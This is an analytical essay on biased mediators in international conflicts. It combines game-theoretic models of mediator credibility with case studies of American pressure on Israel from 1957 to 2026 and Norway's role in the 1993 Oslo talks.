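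In their example, country 2's cost of war is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and country 1's is 0.1. Country 1 can demand *p* + 0.1, which country 2 will always accept, or *p* + 0.5, which country 2 will accept only if its cost is high. Country 1 makes the larger demand because it yields *p* + 0.2 on average, despite a 50% chance of war. Country 2 could prevent the war by proving that its cost was low. But if country 1 would believe an unproven claim, a high-cost country 2 would also claim a low cost and gain 0.4. Sending the claim through a mediator doesn't solve this, because country 2 has a reason to lie to a mediator that passes on what it hears, and country 1 learns nothing from one that doesn't.

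Independent information can break this deadlock. In 1990 the American official Robert Gates gave Indian and Pakistani leaders information they did not have: conclusions from US intelligence and war games about what a war would do to them. A side's willingness to fight is harder for an outsider to observe. Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, doubts that Haig knew Britain would fight before he had spoken to Margaret Thatcher's government. If Haig was only repeating what the British had told him, Galtieri had grounds to discount the warning whichever side Haig favored.

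### Rival models of bias

Robert Rauchhaus built a similar model in 2006 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that impartial mediators do better than biased ones. Salamanca traces the disagreement to definitions. Kydd calls a mediator biased if it shares one side's preference between two deals. Rauchhaus calls a mediator biased if its ideal settlement lies outside the range between the two sides' own ideals. A mediator whose ideal is an even split is therefore impartial by Rauchhaus's definition. But if it had to choose between player 1 keeping 0.42 and keeping 0.5, it would prefer 0.5, as player 1 would. This kind of preference makes a mediator credible in Kydd's 2003 model, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

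Alastair Smith and Allan Stam (2003) drop the assumption that one side has private information. In their model, the disputants fight a series of battles and disagree about who will win the next one, and each thinks the other is mistaken. Biased mediators are ineffective in this model. Katja Favretto's 2009 work studies mediators who back a settlement with rewards or threats of punishment. A party facing such a mediator has to judge whether the mediator will carry out its threat, which is a different question from whether the mediator is honest about the opponent.

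In Salamanca's own model, the mediator has no stake in the outcome and cannot lie. One side, the agent, knows which of two situations is real, and the other side, the principal, must choose a policy. In a civil war, the agent might be a rebel movement that knows its own resolve, and the principal a government deciding what to offer. The mediator commits in advance to a plan for turning the agent's confidential report into a recommendation, and the recommendation may be deliberately vague. A biased mediator is one that chooses the plan best for the side it favors.

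No mediator can help if the agent is too likely to be in a situation where it would want to lie. If that situation is unlikely, mediators biased toward either side choose the same plan, provided the principal would not react to the truth much more strongly than the agent would like. If the principal would react that strongly, a mediator on the principal's side still conveys information, but one on the agent's side conveys nothing, to protect the agent.

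One of Salamanca's examples places policies on a number line. The agent wants policy 0 in the first situation and 2 in the second, while the principal wants 1 in the first and 11 in the second. The second situation has a probability of 10%. Without information, the principal chooses 2. Under the mediation plan that is best for the principal, it chooses either 1 or 3 in the first situation and always 3 in the second. If losses grow with the square of the distance from the ideal policy, the agent's loss rises from 4 to about 4.6 on average in the first situation and from 0 to 1 in the second, so the agent would be better off without mediation in either case.

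The agent may still be unable to refuse the mediator. The principal might take a refusal as evidence of the second situation and choose 11, which would be far worse for the agent. Salamanca thinks the agent could avoid this by explaining that it would refuse in either situation, so the principal can learn nothing from its refusal. This works only if the principal accepts the explanation, and a weak party that cannot risk a misunderstanding may prefer to accept the mediator.

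### Peace through secrecy

A mediator can also influence the parties by controlling what each learns about the other. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) use mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules will lead self-interested people to reveal what they know. In their model, a neutral mediator who has no information of its own and cannot enforce anything can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

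In their model, each side is either strong or weak, and only that side knows which. Suppose 40% of parties are strong and war destroys a fifth of the 100 points the two sides are dividing. Two equally matched sides can each expect 40 points from a war. A strong side fighting a weak one can expect 60, and the weak one 20. A strong side that knows its opponent is weak will therefore refuse an even split, and a weak side is tempted to pose as strong.

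The mediator hears each side in private and then follows a protocol that both sides know. The formulas in *Mediation and Peace* give the following protocol for these numbers.

| Private reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 in favor of the strong side in 75% of cases and 50–50 in the other 25% |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 in 37.5% of cases and quits in the other 62.5%, after which the sides fight |

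A strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal knows only that its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong. Fighting would bring it 60 points against a weak opponent or 40 against a strong one, an average of 50, so it has no reason to reject the proposal. A weak side that posed as strong would sometimes get 60 points but would also risk war against a strong opponent. It can expect 47 points whether it lies or tells the truth, so it has no reason to lie.

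Under this protocol, 10% of disputes end in war. If the two sides instead announced their strength to each other, the best truthful arrangement would lead to war in about 13% of disputes. If they revealed nothing, at least 40% would end in war. Secrecy also slightly helps a weak side facing a strong one, raising its average from 40 points in the open talks to 42.5.

The best protocol, however, minimizes the number of wars and protects weak parties only where that serves this aim. With these war payoffs, it hides a side's weakness from a strong opponent only when between a third and a half of parties are strong. If more are strong, everyone accepts an even split, so the mediator has no need to hide weakness. If fewer are strong, the mediator always proposes 60–40 to an unequal pair, which reveals to the strong side that its opponent is weak. The mediator must also quit some of these talks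 to discourage bluffing. When a fifth of parties are strong, a third of the unequal pairs go to war, although both sides would have accepted 60–40.

This result is compatible with Fey and Ramsay's because the two models involve different secrets. In their model, a country's secret is its own cost of war, which does not affect what its opponent would gain by fighting. Here the secret is military strength, so learning that the other side is weak makes a country more willing to fight. *Biased Mediation* (2024) extends this approach to mediators that favor one side. It finds that they can prevent as many wars as neutral ones by giving the favored side a larger share and the other side a better chance of peace.

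All of this depends on the mediator's willingness to quit. When both sides report that they are strong, the mediator must usually walk away and let them fight, even though an even split would satisfy both. If the parties expected the mediator to relent, every weak side would claim to be strong. Kydd had already objected to earlier models of this type, arguing that a mediator who wants to prevent conflict would not deliberately allow it. Hörner and colleagues offer evidence that mediators and disputants recognize the value of a commitment to quit, but acknowledge that without one, mediation may work no better than direct talks.

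## When the mediator presses its own, stronger ally

A weaker party may have good reason to accept a mediator that favors its opponent, because nobody else may be able to get that opponent to change its position. Touval made this argument in 1975, when most writers still assumed that a mediator had to be neutral. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, links it to events in the Middle East at the time, where President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had just bet that Kissinger's closeness to Israel would work in Egypt's favor. Touval's argument differs from Kydd's, which explains why a party might believe a mediator on its own side.

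African nationalists in Rhodesia reasoned much as Sadat did. According to Zartman and Touval, they thought British and American mediation promising because they suspected both countries of sympathizing with the white settlers. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation in 1966 because the Soviet Union had close enough ties to India to bring it into an agreement, and wanted to do so out of concern about China's influence in Pakistan.

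Pressure on a stronger ally works only if the ally depends on something the mediator can still withhold. The mediator must be willing to withhold it, even if the ally has supporters in the mediator's legislature. The ally's leader must also be able to yield and stay in office, or at least expect to.

The talks on reuniting Cyprus, which ended in 2004, show how the argument can fail. Turkey thought the European Union and the United Nations favored the Greek Cypriots, so it expected them to secure Greek Cypriot consent. But the Union had already promised Cyprus membership with or without a settlement, and Greece could threaten to veto the Union's decisions. The UN mediators had assumed that Turkey was the obstacle and gave little thought to the Greek Cypriot side. Turkish Cypriot voters approved the plan, but Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. Zartman concludes that a biased mediator needs to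 still have benefits to offer the side it favors. The United States, for example, supplied Israel with arms while inducing it to withdraw from parts of Sinai and the Golan Heights.

A mediator can do better to threaten the stronger side when that side depends on it. In the earlier example of two sides dividing 100 points, a 10-point threat worked better against the weaker side, B, than against A. But if A relies on the mediator for arms, and the mediator can therefore lower A's walk-away value by 20 points, the chance of agreement rises to 42%, compared with 38% for the threat against B. B also gets 37.5 points instead of the 27.5 it would get without a threat. Any threat against A of more than about 15 points works better than the 10-point threat against B. A mediator that wants only an agreement would then press A, provided that doing so does it no political harm at home.

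### Sinai, 1957

Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in the autumn of 1956. Britain and France soon withdrew, but Israel demanded guarantees before it would leave the Gaza Strip and Sharm el-Sheikh, which controls the sea route to Israel's southern port. Israel bought most of its weapons from France, so President Dwight Eisenhower's leverage was mainly financial. Americans were sending Israel roughly $100 million a year in donations and bond purchases, and Eisenhower was considering UN sanctions that could have stopped this private money as well as government aid.

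On February 20, 1957, congressional leaders declined to support sanctions. Eisenhower went on television that evening anyway and said that the United Nations had no choice but to put pressure on Israel. Israel announced its withdrawal on March 1 and left within weeks. In return it got UN troops in both places and American support for free passage through the straits. Israel had also wanted to keep Egypt out of Gaza, but Egyptian officials returned there within days.

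Eisenhower could risk a quarrel with Congress because he had just won re-election by a landslide and could not run again. His opponents thought he was pressing a weak country. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, objected that the United Nations had imposed no sanctions on the Soviet Union for crushing the Hungarian uprising, and should not have one rule for strong countries and another for weak ones. Johnson was comparing Israel with the Soviet Union, but in its dispute with Egypt, Israel was the stronger side.

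The case is also close to enforcement, because Eisenhower relied on the prospect of sanctions and Egypt and Israel signed no agreement with each other.

### The reassessment of 1975

In March 1975 Kissinger's talks on a second Israeli withdrawal in Sinai broke down. Israel would not give up two mountain passes and the oil fields unless Egypt formally renounced war. President Gerald Ford held Israel responsible and announced a "reassessment" of American policy in the region. According to Zartman and Touval, the administration delayed deliveries of military equipment, put off considering Israel's requests for new aid, and discussed moving the talks to a conference in Geneva, where Israel would have faced the Soviet Union as well as several Arab states. They call these measures effective leverage. In September Israel agreed to leave the passes and the oil fields.

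The pressure had met strong resistance in Washington, where 76 of the 100 senators signed a letter in May urging Ford to be responsive to Israel's military and economic needs. The letter gave Israeli leaders reason to think the delays would not last. The final agreement also came with large rewards, including about $2 billion in aid and American monitors in Sinai, in addition to Kissinger's promise of oil. It is hard to tell whether Israel moved because of the delays or the rewards, but the rewards probably made it easier for Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to defend the withdrawal at home.

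American pressure on Israel gained territory for Egypt, but the United States also promised Israel that it would not recognize or negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) until the PLO accepted Israel's right to exist and the relevant UN resolutions. The Palestinians, who were weaker than either Egypt or Israel and had no seat at the talks, thus lost access to the mediator.

### The loan guarantees of 1991 and 1992

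In September 1991 Israel, under Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir, asked the United States to guarantee $10 billion in loans so that it could borrow cheaply to house immigrants from the Soviet Union. President George H. W. Bush asked Congress to postpone the matter for 120 days. He and his secretary of state, James Baker, later insisted that Israel first stop building settlements in the occupied territories, and Shamir refused. Shamir attended the Madrid peace conference in October, but he had agreed to go, with conditions, in early August, before the dispute over the loans escalated.

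Baker also threatened to blame whichever party refused to attend the Madrid conference, which he described as leaving a dead cat on its doorstep. He said that on some days this felt like his only leverage. Siniver (2022), in *The Power to Blame as a Source of Leverage*, credits the threat with helping to bring the parties to Madrid. He argues that such a threat works when the mediator saves it for last, the target believes it, and the target is already in a weak bargaining position. Baker used it on Syria and the PLO as well as on Israel, so the United States was pressing its ally and its ally's opponents at the same time.

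Shamir lost the June 1992 election to Rabin, who stopped most new settlement building but let thousands of homes already under construction go ahead. Bush agreed to the guarantees that August. Withholding them had not made Shamir yield, but it may have helped Rabin, who was more willing to do so, win the election. Israeli voters also had other reasons to want a change.

Bush complained at a press conference that he was "one lonely little guy" facing a thousand lobbyists. In exit polls, his support among Jewish voters fell from about a third in 1988 to about a tenth in 1992, when he lost the presidency. The weak economy and Ross Perot's candidacy explain his defeat better than the loan dispute, but later presidents could easily take the defeat as a warning.

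### The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025

President Donald Trump's pressure on Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in 2025 was mostly diplomatic and personal. In September, Israel bombed a compound in Qatar, an American ally, that housed Hamas's political leaders. According to Al-Monitor (2025), Trump used Arab anger over the strike to win Arab governments' support for a plan to end the Gaza war before presenting it to Netanyahu, and the plan included terms Netanyahu had sworn never to accept, especially on a Palestinian state. Trump also had Netanyahu call Qatar's prime minister from the White House to apologize. Trump did not publicly threaten to withhold arms, but Netanyahu knew how much Israel relied on them.

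Netanyahu accepted the plan on September 29. The first phase required Israel to stop fighting, pull back partway and release hundreds of Palestinian prisoners. Pressing Netanyahu seems to have done Trump little political harm at home, since he was in his last term and Republicans in Congress seldom opposed him.

Hamas's reaction to the telephone call fits Touval's argument closely. Two Palestinian officials said that it helped persuade Hamas that Trump might be able to hold Israel to a deal even after the group had given up its hostages, according to FBC News' *Trump persuades Hamas to accept Gaza ceasefire terms* (2025). (Hamas had an interest in presenting its decision as a calculated gamble, so this testimony may leave out how little choice it had.)

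The pressure on Hamas was much harsher. FOX 21's *At a key moment in talks that led to the Gaza ceasefire* describes the plan as essentially a demand for surrender, since Hamas was to free every hostage within 72 hours, give up power and disarm. Shelton and Kapoor (2025) report in *Middle East* that Trump gave the group three or four days to answer and said Israel would otherwise be free to act as it saw fit. Qatar, Egypt and Turkey, which had the closest ties to Hamas and carried its messages, also urged it to respond positively, according to Axios' *Qatar, Egypt and Turkey urge Hamas to accept Trump's Gaza peace plan* (2025).

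Each side's friends were therefore pressing their own side. The Nightly reports that on October 8 the prime minister of Qatar, one of Hamas's friends, also slipped a note to the American envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, asking them to push Israel to compromise. But the penalties for refusing were very unequal. Netanyahu risked a rupture with Trump, while Hamas risked a renewed offensive in Gaza with American approval.

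The order of the concessions was also unequal. Hamas gave up the hostages, its main source of leverage, in the first phase. According to The Business Standard's *Trusting Trump*, for the later phases it had no enforceable written guarantee, only verbal assurances from the United States, Egypt, Qatar and Turkey that Trump would not let Israel resume the war.

### Gaza since the ceasefire

More than a year later, Israel and Hamas had still not carried out most of the plan. In July 2026 the Board of Peace, which Trump set up to oversee the plan, agreed with Hamas on 15 points for disarming Gaza's armed groups and transferring power to a Palestinian government of technocrats. Israel's cabinet approved the entry of an international stabilization force that month but soon suspended the decision. An Israeli official said the 15 points contradicted secret understandings between Israel and the United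 States (Ravid, 2026, *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment*).

In November the White House was still asking Netanyahu to admit the force, let 4,000 vetted Palestinians leave to train as police in Egypt, and allow in mobile homes and materials for water projects. Part of the difficulty, according to Ravid (2026) in *Scoop*, was that Trump had endorsed Netanyahu shortly before Israel's election on October 27 and expected him to reciprocate afterward. Like the European Union in Cyprus, he had given the reward before getting the concession. Netanyahu's supporters loathed many of the measures, and Netanyahu said that as a caretaker he could not approve them, although he had accepted the plan long before the election.

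The Board of Peace then began to blame Netanyahu in public. One of its advisers said in The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework* that Israelis who wondered why Hamas's demilitarization had not begun "should ask their own government." Kushner also pressed Netanyahu by phone. On November 29 the cabinet approved a first deployment, which is expected to include troops from Morocco and Uganda. By then Netanyahu was close to losing office, and American officials wanted his approval partly so that he could not attack the decision later from the opposition.

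This step was limited. Under the 15 points, disarmament begins only after a two-week ceasefire. Israel had refused that ceasefire and was still striking Gaza daily. Hamas asked for a "genuine ceasefire" and repeated its commitment to disarm, according to Newsday's *Hamas urges real ceasefire in Gaza and repeats commitment to disarm* (2026). Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026) reports that Netanyahu replied to criticism by accusing Hamas of violating its commitments, and that Nickolay Mladenov, the head of the Board of Peace, told the Security Council that both sides were to blame for the delays.

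On December 6 an Israeli airstrike killed Hamas's military chief, Nafiz Sobaih (Scripps News, *Israeli strike kills Hamas' military chief in Gaza*, 2026). The same day the opposition leader, Gadi Eisenkot, told Israel's president that he had formed a government, which still needed parliament's approval (CBS News, *Israeli opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot tells president he has formed a new government*). Eisenkot had promised during the campaign to implement Trump's plan. If he does, the United States will have got more from a new prime minister than from the one it had pressed, as it did in 1992.

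### Which cases people remember

Mediators do not always press the weaker side. In each of these cases the United States pressed the side that could more easily do without an agreement, because that side depended on American money, arms or diplomatic support. Jimmy Carter pressed Menachem Begin in the same way in 1978. How far each president went depended a good deal on his political position at home. Eisenhower defied the leaders of Congress, while Ford combined his delays with large rewards after most of the Senate had objected.

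Critics of mediation may well be remembering selectively, because a rebel leader who signs under threat has every reason to say so, while a prime minister who quietly gives way to an ally may prefer to present the concession as his own idea. But the cases in which Washington pressed Israel are also a selective sample. They involve one mediator and one ally, and people remember them partly because Israel's friends in Congress made the quarrels public. Zartman and Touval offer the reassessment as a rare example of leverage in negotiations where critics constantly faulted the United States for applying too little. Aaron Miller, a former American negotiator whom Siniver quotes, admitted that he and many colleagues had acted as "Israel's attorney", which suggests that pressure on Israel was the exception.

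A fair test would count every mediation in which the stronger side depended on the mediator, including those in which the mediator asked nothing of it. It would also record the pressure on both sides, because the mediators who pressed Israel in 1991 and 2025 also pressed its opponents. Until someone does this, the cases support a narrower accusation, that mediators press hardest where doing so causes them the least political trouble at home. The party with the least political support in the mediator's capital is often, but not necessarily, the weaker side.

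## Norway and the Palestinians in the Oslo talks of 1993

In 1993 Norway hosted secret talks between Israel and the PLO that led to the Oslo accord, the first agreement between them. Norway had no means of threatening Israel and little means of threatening the PLO. Yet according to Waage (2005), in *Norway’s Role in the Middle East Peace Talks*, the Norwegians repeatedly pressed the Palestinians to accept Israel's terms and hardly pressed Israel on those terms. Norway's Foreign Ministry had commissioned the research from Hilde Henriksen Waage, a Norwegian historian.

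The PLO was much the weaker side. It had lost its funding from the Gulf states because its chairman, Yasser Arafat, had seemed to support Saddam Hussein after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It also had no seat at the official peace talks in Washington, where Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza were negotiating with Israel. Israel could wait, although its foreign minister, Shimon Peres, wanted a deal while the PLO was weak.

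Arafat had first suggested Norway as a channel in 1979 and did so again several times in the 1980s. He valued Norway's closeness to Israel and the United States, much as Sadat had valued Kissinger's closeness to Israel. But Kissinger could delay arms and aid to Israel, whereas Norway had no similar means of putting pressure on it.

### Two drafts

The talks began in January 1993 near Sarpsborg, between two Israeli academics with no official position and three PLO officials. The Norwegians booked the flights, paid the bills and stayed out of the room. The main organizers were Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran the research institute Fafo, and his wife, the diplomat Mona Juul. Under the ground rules, everything was secret and either side could retract any position.

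By March the negotiators had a joint draft. Israel would leave Gaza completely, and Egypt or an international body would administer the territory temporarily. Palestinians would gradually take over powers in the West Bank, and foreign donors would pay for a large aid program. The draft also contained proposals to extend Palestinian self-rule to East Jerusalem and send unresolved disputes to binding arbitration. An outside administrator and an arbitrator would have given the PLO some protection against Israel, which was much stronger.

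In early May the PLO's chief negotiator, Ahmed Qurei, known as Abu Ala, made his own threat, telling Rød-Larsen that the Palestinians would end the talks unless Israel sent officials. Norway's new foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, attended the round of May 8 and 9, which made it awkward for Israel to keep sending academics. Later that month Israel sent Uri Savir, the director general of its foreign ministry. The PLO's threat probably worked because Peres wanted the deal, but Norway had also helped get Israel to send officials.

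Israel's terms became harder once officials joined the talks. Yoel Singer, a lawyer who had spent 20 years with the Israeli army, wrote a new draft and presented it in early July. He had removed the arbitration, the outside administration of Gaza and the reference to East Jerusalem. The Palestinians would have autonomy in Gaza and partial autonomy in the main West Bank towns, starting with Jericho, but only over education, health, tourism, welfare and taxation. Israel would keep control of internal and external security. It would consult the Palestinians on how to redeploy its troops but would not need their agreement.

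On July 10 the PLO replied with 26 demands. It wanted Israel to carry out UN Security Council Resolution 242, which the PLO read as requiring full withdrawal from the occupied territories. It also wanted shared control of the crossings to Jordan, outside arbitration, and roads between Gaza and the West Bank that would be outside Israeli jurisdiction.

The Norwegians scolded the Palestinians for going back on what the two sides had agreed, although they had excused Israel's revision of the Sarpsborg draft, which was at least as drastic, as a matter of "red lines" that the PLO had to accept. One relevant difference was that the academics who negotiated the Sarpsborg draft could not commit the Israeli government. But the PLO had not accepted Singer's draft either. Its negotiators had only taken it to their leaders in Tunis for a decision, and the rules allowed both sides to change their minds.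 This is among the clearest signs of unequal treatment in Waage's account, because the Norwegians reacted differently to similar conduct by the two sides.

### Holst's meetings with Arafat

Holst used an official visit to Tunisia to meet Arafat on July 13. The Israelis had told him which questions to ask and which red lines to convey. Arafat was not sure that Israel wanted a deal, and the Norwegians assured him that it did. Much of the conversation concerned the roads between Gaza and the West Bank. Holst insisted that Israel would never accept an extraterritorial corridor and proposed "safe passage" instead, a phrase he seems to have come up with himself.

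Holst was skilled at finding wording, but "safe passage" was not equivalent to an extraterritorial road. The road would have given the Palestinians a right they could use without Israel's permission, whereas Waage judged that "safe passage" promised nothing. Israel did not open a safe-passage route until October 1999 and closed it a year later, when the second Palestinian uprising began.

Holst then wrote Peres a long letter about the meeting. He said he had been "friendly but firm" and had told Arafat the PLO could never get a better deal. He also said he thought Arafat would accept the weaker wording on the roads. Rød-Larsen and Juul took the letter to Jerusalem and briefed the Israelis. Waage (2008), in *Postscript to Oslo*, adds that they also delivered Holst's full minutes of the meeting. This detail comes from a 2005 book by the Norwegian journalist Odd Karsten Tveit, who had evidently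 seen documents that Waage had not.

The Israelis wanted to know more about Arafat's position on the roads, so Holst saw him again on July 20. Arafat would not give a definite answer. Holst told him that the Palestinians could later convert self-rule into full independence, though neither Norway nor Singer's draft could guarantee this. He warned that delaying the agreement over a formula would probably be a "fateful mistake", and urged Arafat to have the document ready for signing at the next round, which began on July 24.

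At that round the Palestinians still held out on most issues. This surprised the Israelis, because the Norwegians had led them to believe that Arafat understood he had to compromise. With the talks close to collapse, Savir offered the PLO mutual recognition, which it badly wanted, if it accepted Israel's latest version of the declaration. Israel then declined to schedule another meeting until the PLO said through the Norwegians that it was ready to modify its positions.

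### Settling the text by telephone

In mid-August Peres asked the Norwegians to join him in Stockholm, which he was visiting. He did not want to speak to Arafat himself, so on August 18 Holst negotiated with Arafat in eight hours of phone calls to Tunis, relying on what the Israelis told him. Arafat had several colleagues with him but was unhappy about discussing legal details in English, which he spoke poorly. Holst and his team were advising the Israelis, while the PLO had no international advisers in Tunis. Negotiators initialed the declaration in Oslo two days later.

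The letters of recognition still had to be written. Israel wanted the PLO to accept seven points, while in its own letter Israel would only recognize the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people and agree to negotiate with it. The PLO had already dropped its demand that Israel, too, renounce violence. During these talks Holst gave the Palestinians a note suggesting it was time to give way on certain points, which made them angry and suspicious.

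In early September Holst spent two days in Paris telephoning Tunis on Peres's behalf. The only result was that Arafat agreed to recognize Israel's right "to exist in peace and security" instead of its right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". The PLO lost a phrase that tied recognition to borders, which the two sides had yet to discuss.

Israel made concessions too. In the final round, on September 9 and 10, it stopped insisting that the PLO take responsibility for violence by all Palestinians in the occupied territories. Instead, Arafat wrote to Holst that the PLO would call on Palestinians there to reject violence. Peres promised in a letter to Holst, which was meant to stay secret, that Palestinian institutions in Jerusalem could stay open. By writing to Holst, each side could make a promise without making it directly to the other. Israel and the PLO signed the declaration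 in Washington on September 13.

### How Norway pressed the PLO

Conveying Israel's red lines was ordinary work for a communicator, and would have been fair if the Norwegians had conveyed the PLO's as firmly. Holst did convey at least one, warning Peres that leaving Jericho out of the agreement would give Arafat an "impossible sales problem" with his own people. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin had strongly opposed including Jericho, but the final agreement included it.

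The reports on where Arafat might yield could have done the PLO more harm. In the earlier example of two sides dividing 100 points, suppose the mediator tells A that B will settle for anything above 15. A can then demand nearly 85, and B can do little except insist that the mediator is wrong. Similarly, once Peres had read that Arafat would probably accept "safe passage", he had no reason to offer more on the roads. Waage found no evidence that the Norwegians told the PLO where Israel might yield.

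This negative finding is less secure than the positive one. Waage knew Holst's letters mainly through excerpts in books, especially the memoirs of Peres and his deputy, Yossi Beilin. Israeli politicians would naturally quote the letters Holst wrote to Israel, and their books would be less likely to include any useful advice about Israel that he sent Arafat. But Waage also interviewed Abu Ala and used a memoir by another PLO leader, Mahmoud Abbas, so she was not relying on Israeli testimony alone.

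Holst's statement that the PLO would never get a better deal was a forecast, and it turned out to be at least partly wrong. Two weeks later, after the PLO had refused to give way, Israel put recognition on the table. The signed declaration also met some of the objections the PLO had raised in July. It made a Palestinian police force responsible for internal security among Palestinians, and it allowed Palestinians living in Jerusalem to take part in elections, subject to a later agreement. If Arafat had followed Holst's advice on July 13, he might have settled for less. (Israel may have been planning to offer recognition anyway, but Holst did not tell Arafat to wait for it.)

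Jan Egeland, deputy foreign minister in 1993, told Waage that the Norwegians also used to remind the Palestinians that the PLO was the side that needed an agreement. They could offer the Palestinians Norwegian aid and help in raising money from other donors, but they had no comparable argument or reward for Israel.

Waage attributes the imbalance to Norway's wish to protect its own role, and she does not think the Norwegians necessarily agreed with Israel's positions. Israel could end the channel at any time, so Norway first had to remain acceptable to Israel. Holst also had personal reasons to want the talks to succeed. Norway was in the middle of an election campaign, and by September the talks were public and his prestige depended on them. The American negotiator Dennis Ross told Waage that Norway "had to embrace the Israeli position" or there would have been no deal.

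Egeland described Norway's role differently, as constantly persuading reluctant Israelis to negotiate with "overeager" Palestinians. He and Waage may both be right, because Norway could encourage Israel to keep talking and still leave almost all the substantive concessions to the PLO. The arrangements at the meetings made this imbalance harder to notice. The Norwegians gave both delegations the same cars, hotel rooms and speaking time, but only one side got reports on its opponent's private conversations.

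### Why Arafat listened to a friend of Israel

In Kydd's model, a party believes a mediator's advice to concede only if the mediator is partly on its side. The model predicts that Arafat would have ignored Holst's warnings, because Norway leaned toward Israel and badly wanted an agreement. Holst's stake in the talks also grew throughout the summer, which in the model should have made him less and less convincing.

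In July Arafat heard Holst's warnings twice and largely ignored them, and his negotiators went back and held out. The PLO gave way in August, after Israel had offered recognition and refused to set a date for another meeting. Arafat could see both moves without trusting Holst, and he knew the PLO's finances better than any Norwegian did. He may have kept listening to Holst simply because Holst could get answers from Peres, the kind of access that Touval thought made a biased mediator worth having.

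The model may explain Israel's behavior better. Israel had reason to believe Holst's warning about Jericho because he was a friend and unlikely to ask for a concession the deal did not require. Rabin did accept Jericho's inclusion, although the letter can't have been the only reason, since Singer's draft had already named the town. Trust also misled the Israelis, who believed the Norwegians' optimistic reports about Arafat and were unprepared for his resistance in late July.

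### Could Norway have done otherwise?

The PLO gained a good deal. Israel recognized it, and Arafat obtained a base in Gaza and Jericho and control over the Palestinian side of the negotiations. Waage herself writes that the PLO had nothing to lose by entering the channel, and that it accepted Israel's premises, as Norway did. Egeland defended the accord by saying an imperfect peace was better than a perfect war.

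The agreement left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders for later, and nothing in it pointed toward a Palestinian state. Much of the timetable depended on how Israel judged the Palestinians' performance. These terms may still have been better for the PLO than continued exclusion. That would justify signing, but it would not show that the PLO had to concede so much.

Waage concludes that a weak mediator between very unequal parties can achieve no more than the stronger party will allow, and that only a superpower or the international community could have imposed a fairer agreement. But the United States was already running the talks in Washington, where it backed Israel's refusal to discuss settlements and international law. The PLO's realistic alternative to Norway was therefore the deadlocked Washington talks, in which it had no seat.

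Even so, Norway had choices that required no power over Israel. It could have found the PLO a lawyer as experienced as Singer, or sent advisers to Tunis for the telephone talks. Holst could have told Peres what Arafat demanded without adding what Arafat would probably accept. Israel might have objected if it found out, but it wanted the agreement too, and Abu Ala's threat in May had shown that Israel would sometimes make concessions to keep the channel open.

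Rød-Larsen and Juul rejected Waage's conclusions when her full report came out in 2004. According to her 2008 article, Rød-Larsen said she had misquoted him and had no solid sources. She replies that she sent him the manuscript to check his quotations, as agreed, and that he never commented. His complaint about sources is partly justified, because she lacked the Norwegian documents, but he was keeping a large private archive on the talks himself.

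The Foreign Ministry's criticism concerned Waage more than the events. When the University of Oslo made her a professor in 2007, the ministry's state secretary, Raymond Johansen, said that many people would call her analyses somewhat one-sided and usually directed against Israel. At a parliamentary hearing on September 30, 2026, Jonas Gahr Støre, who had been foreign minister in 2007 and was now prime minister, was asked whether he still stood by those comments. Iversen and Eriksen (2026), in *Hilde Henriksen Waage reagerer på Støre*, report that he defended them as a normal part of public debate, since professors often criticize ministers. Waage called this shocking; she accepted that politicians may disagree with her but objected to a ministry commenting on a university appointment. Støre's defense of the ministry's right to criticize her has no bearing on what Holst said to Arafat.

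### The missing files and the 2026 archive

When Waage began her research in 2001, the ministry gave her access to its classified files, but she found nothing in them on the secret talks from January to September 1993. Holst had died in January 1994, and his widow had no papers on the talks except copies of the final letters. Waage therefore worked from interviews, memoirs and published excerpts. These may be enough to establish the sequence of events, but they are a weak basis for claims about what the Norwegians never said.

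Newspapers took up the case of the missing papers in 2006. Egeland sent the ministry eight documents, none of them from the crucial months of May to August. Rød-Larsen told the head of the National Archives that his papers were private and that he would give them to an archive abroad. He wrote that Fafo had organized the talks partly because the two sides wanted to avoid the filing rules that bind civil servants. The ministry had at first insisted that its former officials return everything, including private notes, but in January 2007 it declared that Rød-Larsen held nothing that was missing from its files and closed the case. *Postscript to Oslo* suggests that fear of what the papers would reveal may have helped to keep them hidden. Waage offers no direct evidence for this, and secrecy during the talks would more simply explain why nobody filed them at first.

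The papers surfaced in February 2026, when Norway's economic-crime police searched the couple's home in an unrelated investigation into their links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and found boxes of documents in the cellar. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor får se dokumenter fra Rød-Larsens kjellerbod* reports that the police kept one box and passed others to the Foreign Ministry, which granted Waage access. *UD vil frigjøre dokumenter fra Oslo-prosessen* (Piene, 2026) reports that the ministry then decided to release the material to everyone.

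On November 5 the ministry and the National Archives put several thousand pages online, dating from 1983 to 2003. Batalden and Möhring (2026) report in *Rød-Larsen og Juuls private Oslo-arkiv er offentliggjort* that a lawyer, John Christian Elden, said Juul and Rød-Larsen had wanted the release and consented to it. The collection combines ministry documents with Rød-Larsen's private papers. According to Nasjonalarkivet's *Arkivene etter Oslo-prosessen*, a smaller amount of material is not openly available for copyright or privacy reasons, and researchers must ask the ministry for access to it. Because much of the collection comes from one participant's papers, a document's absence from it would not prove that the document never existed.

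Historians do not seem to have published a detailed assessment of the collection in its first month, so the early accounts come from journalists. The Jerusalem Post's *Release of hidden Norwegian documents reveals secret Oslo negotiations* describes a four-page memo that Holst sent Peres on July 27, 1993, after a 45-minute conversation with Abu Ala. The memo supports Waage's point that Holst reported the PLO's private thinking to Israel. In it, for example, Holst told Peres that Arafat might make a public statement on terrorism and the PLO charter before the signing if the two sides agreed on the wording first.

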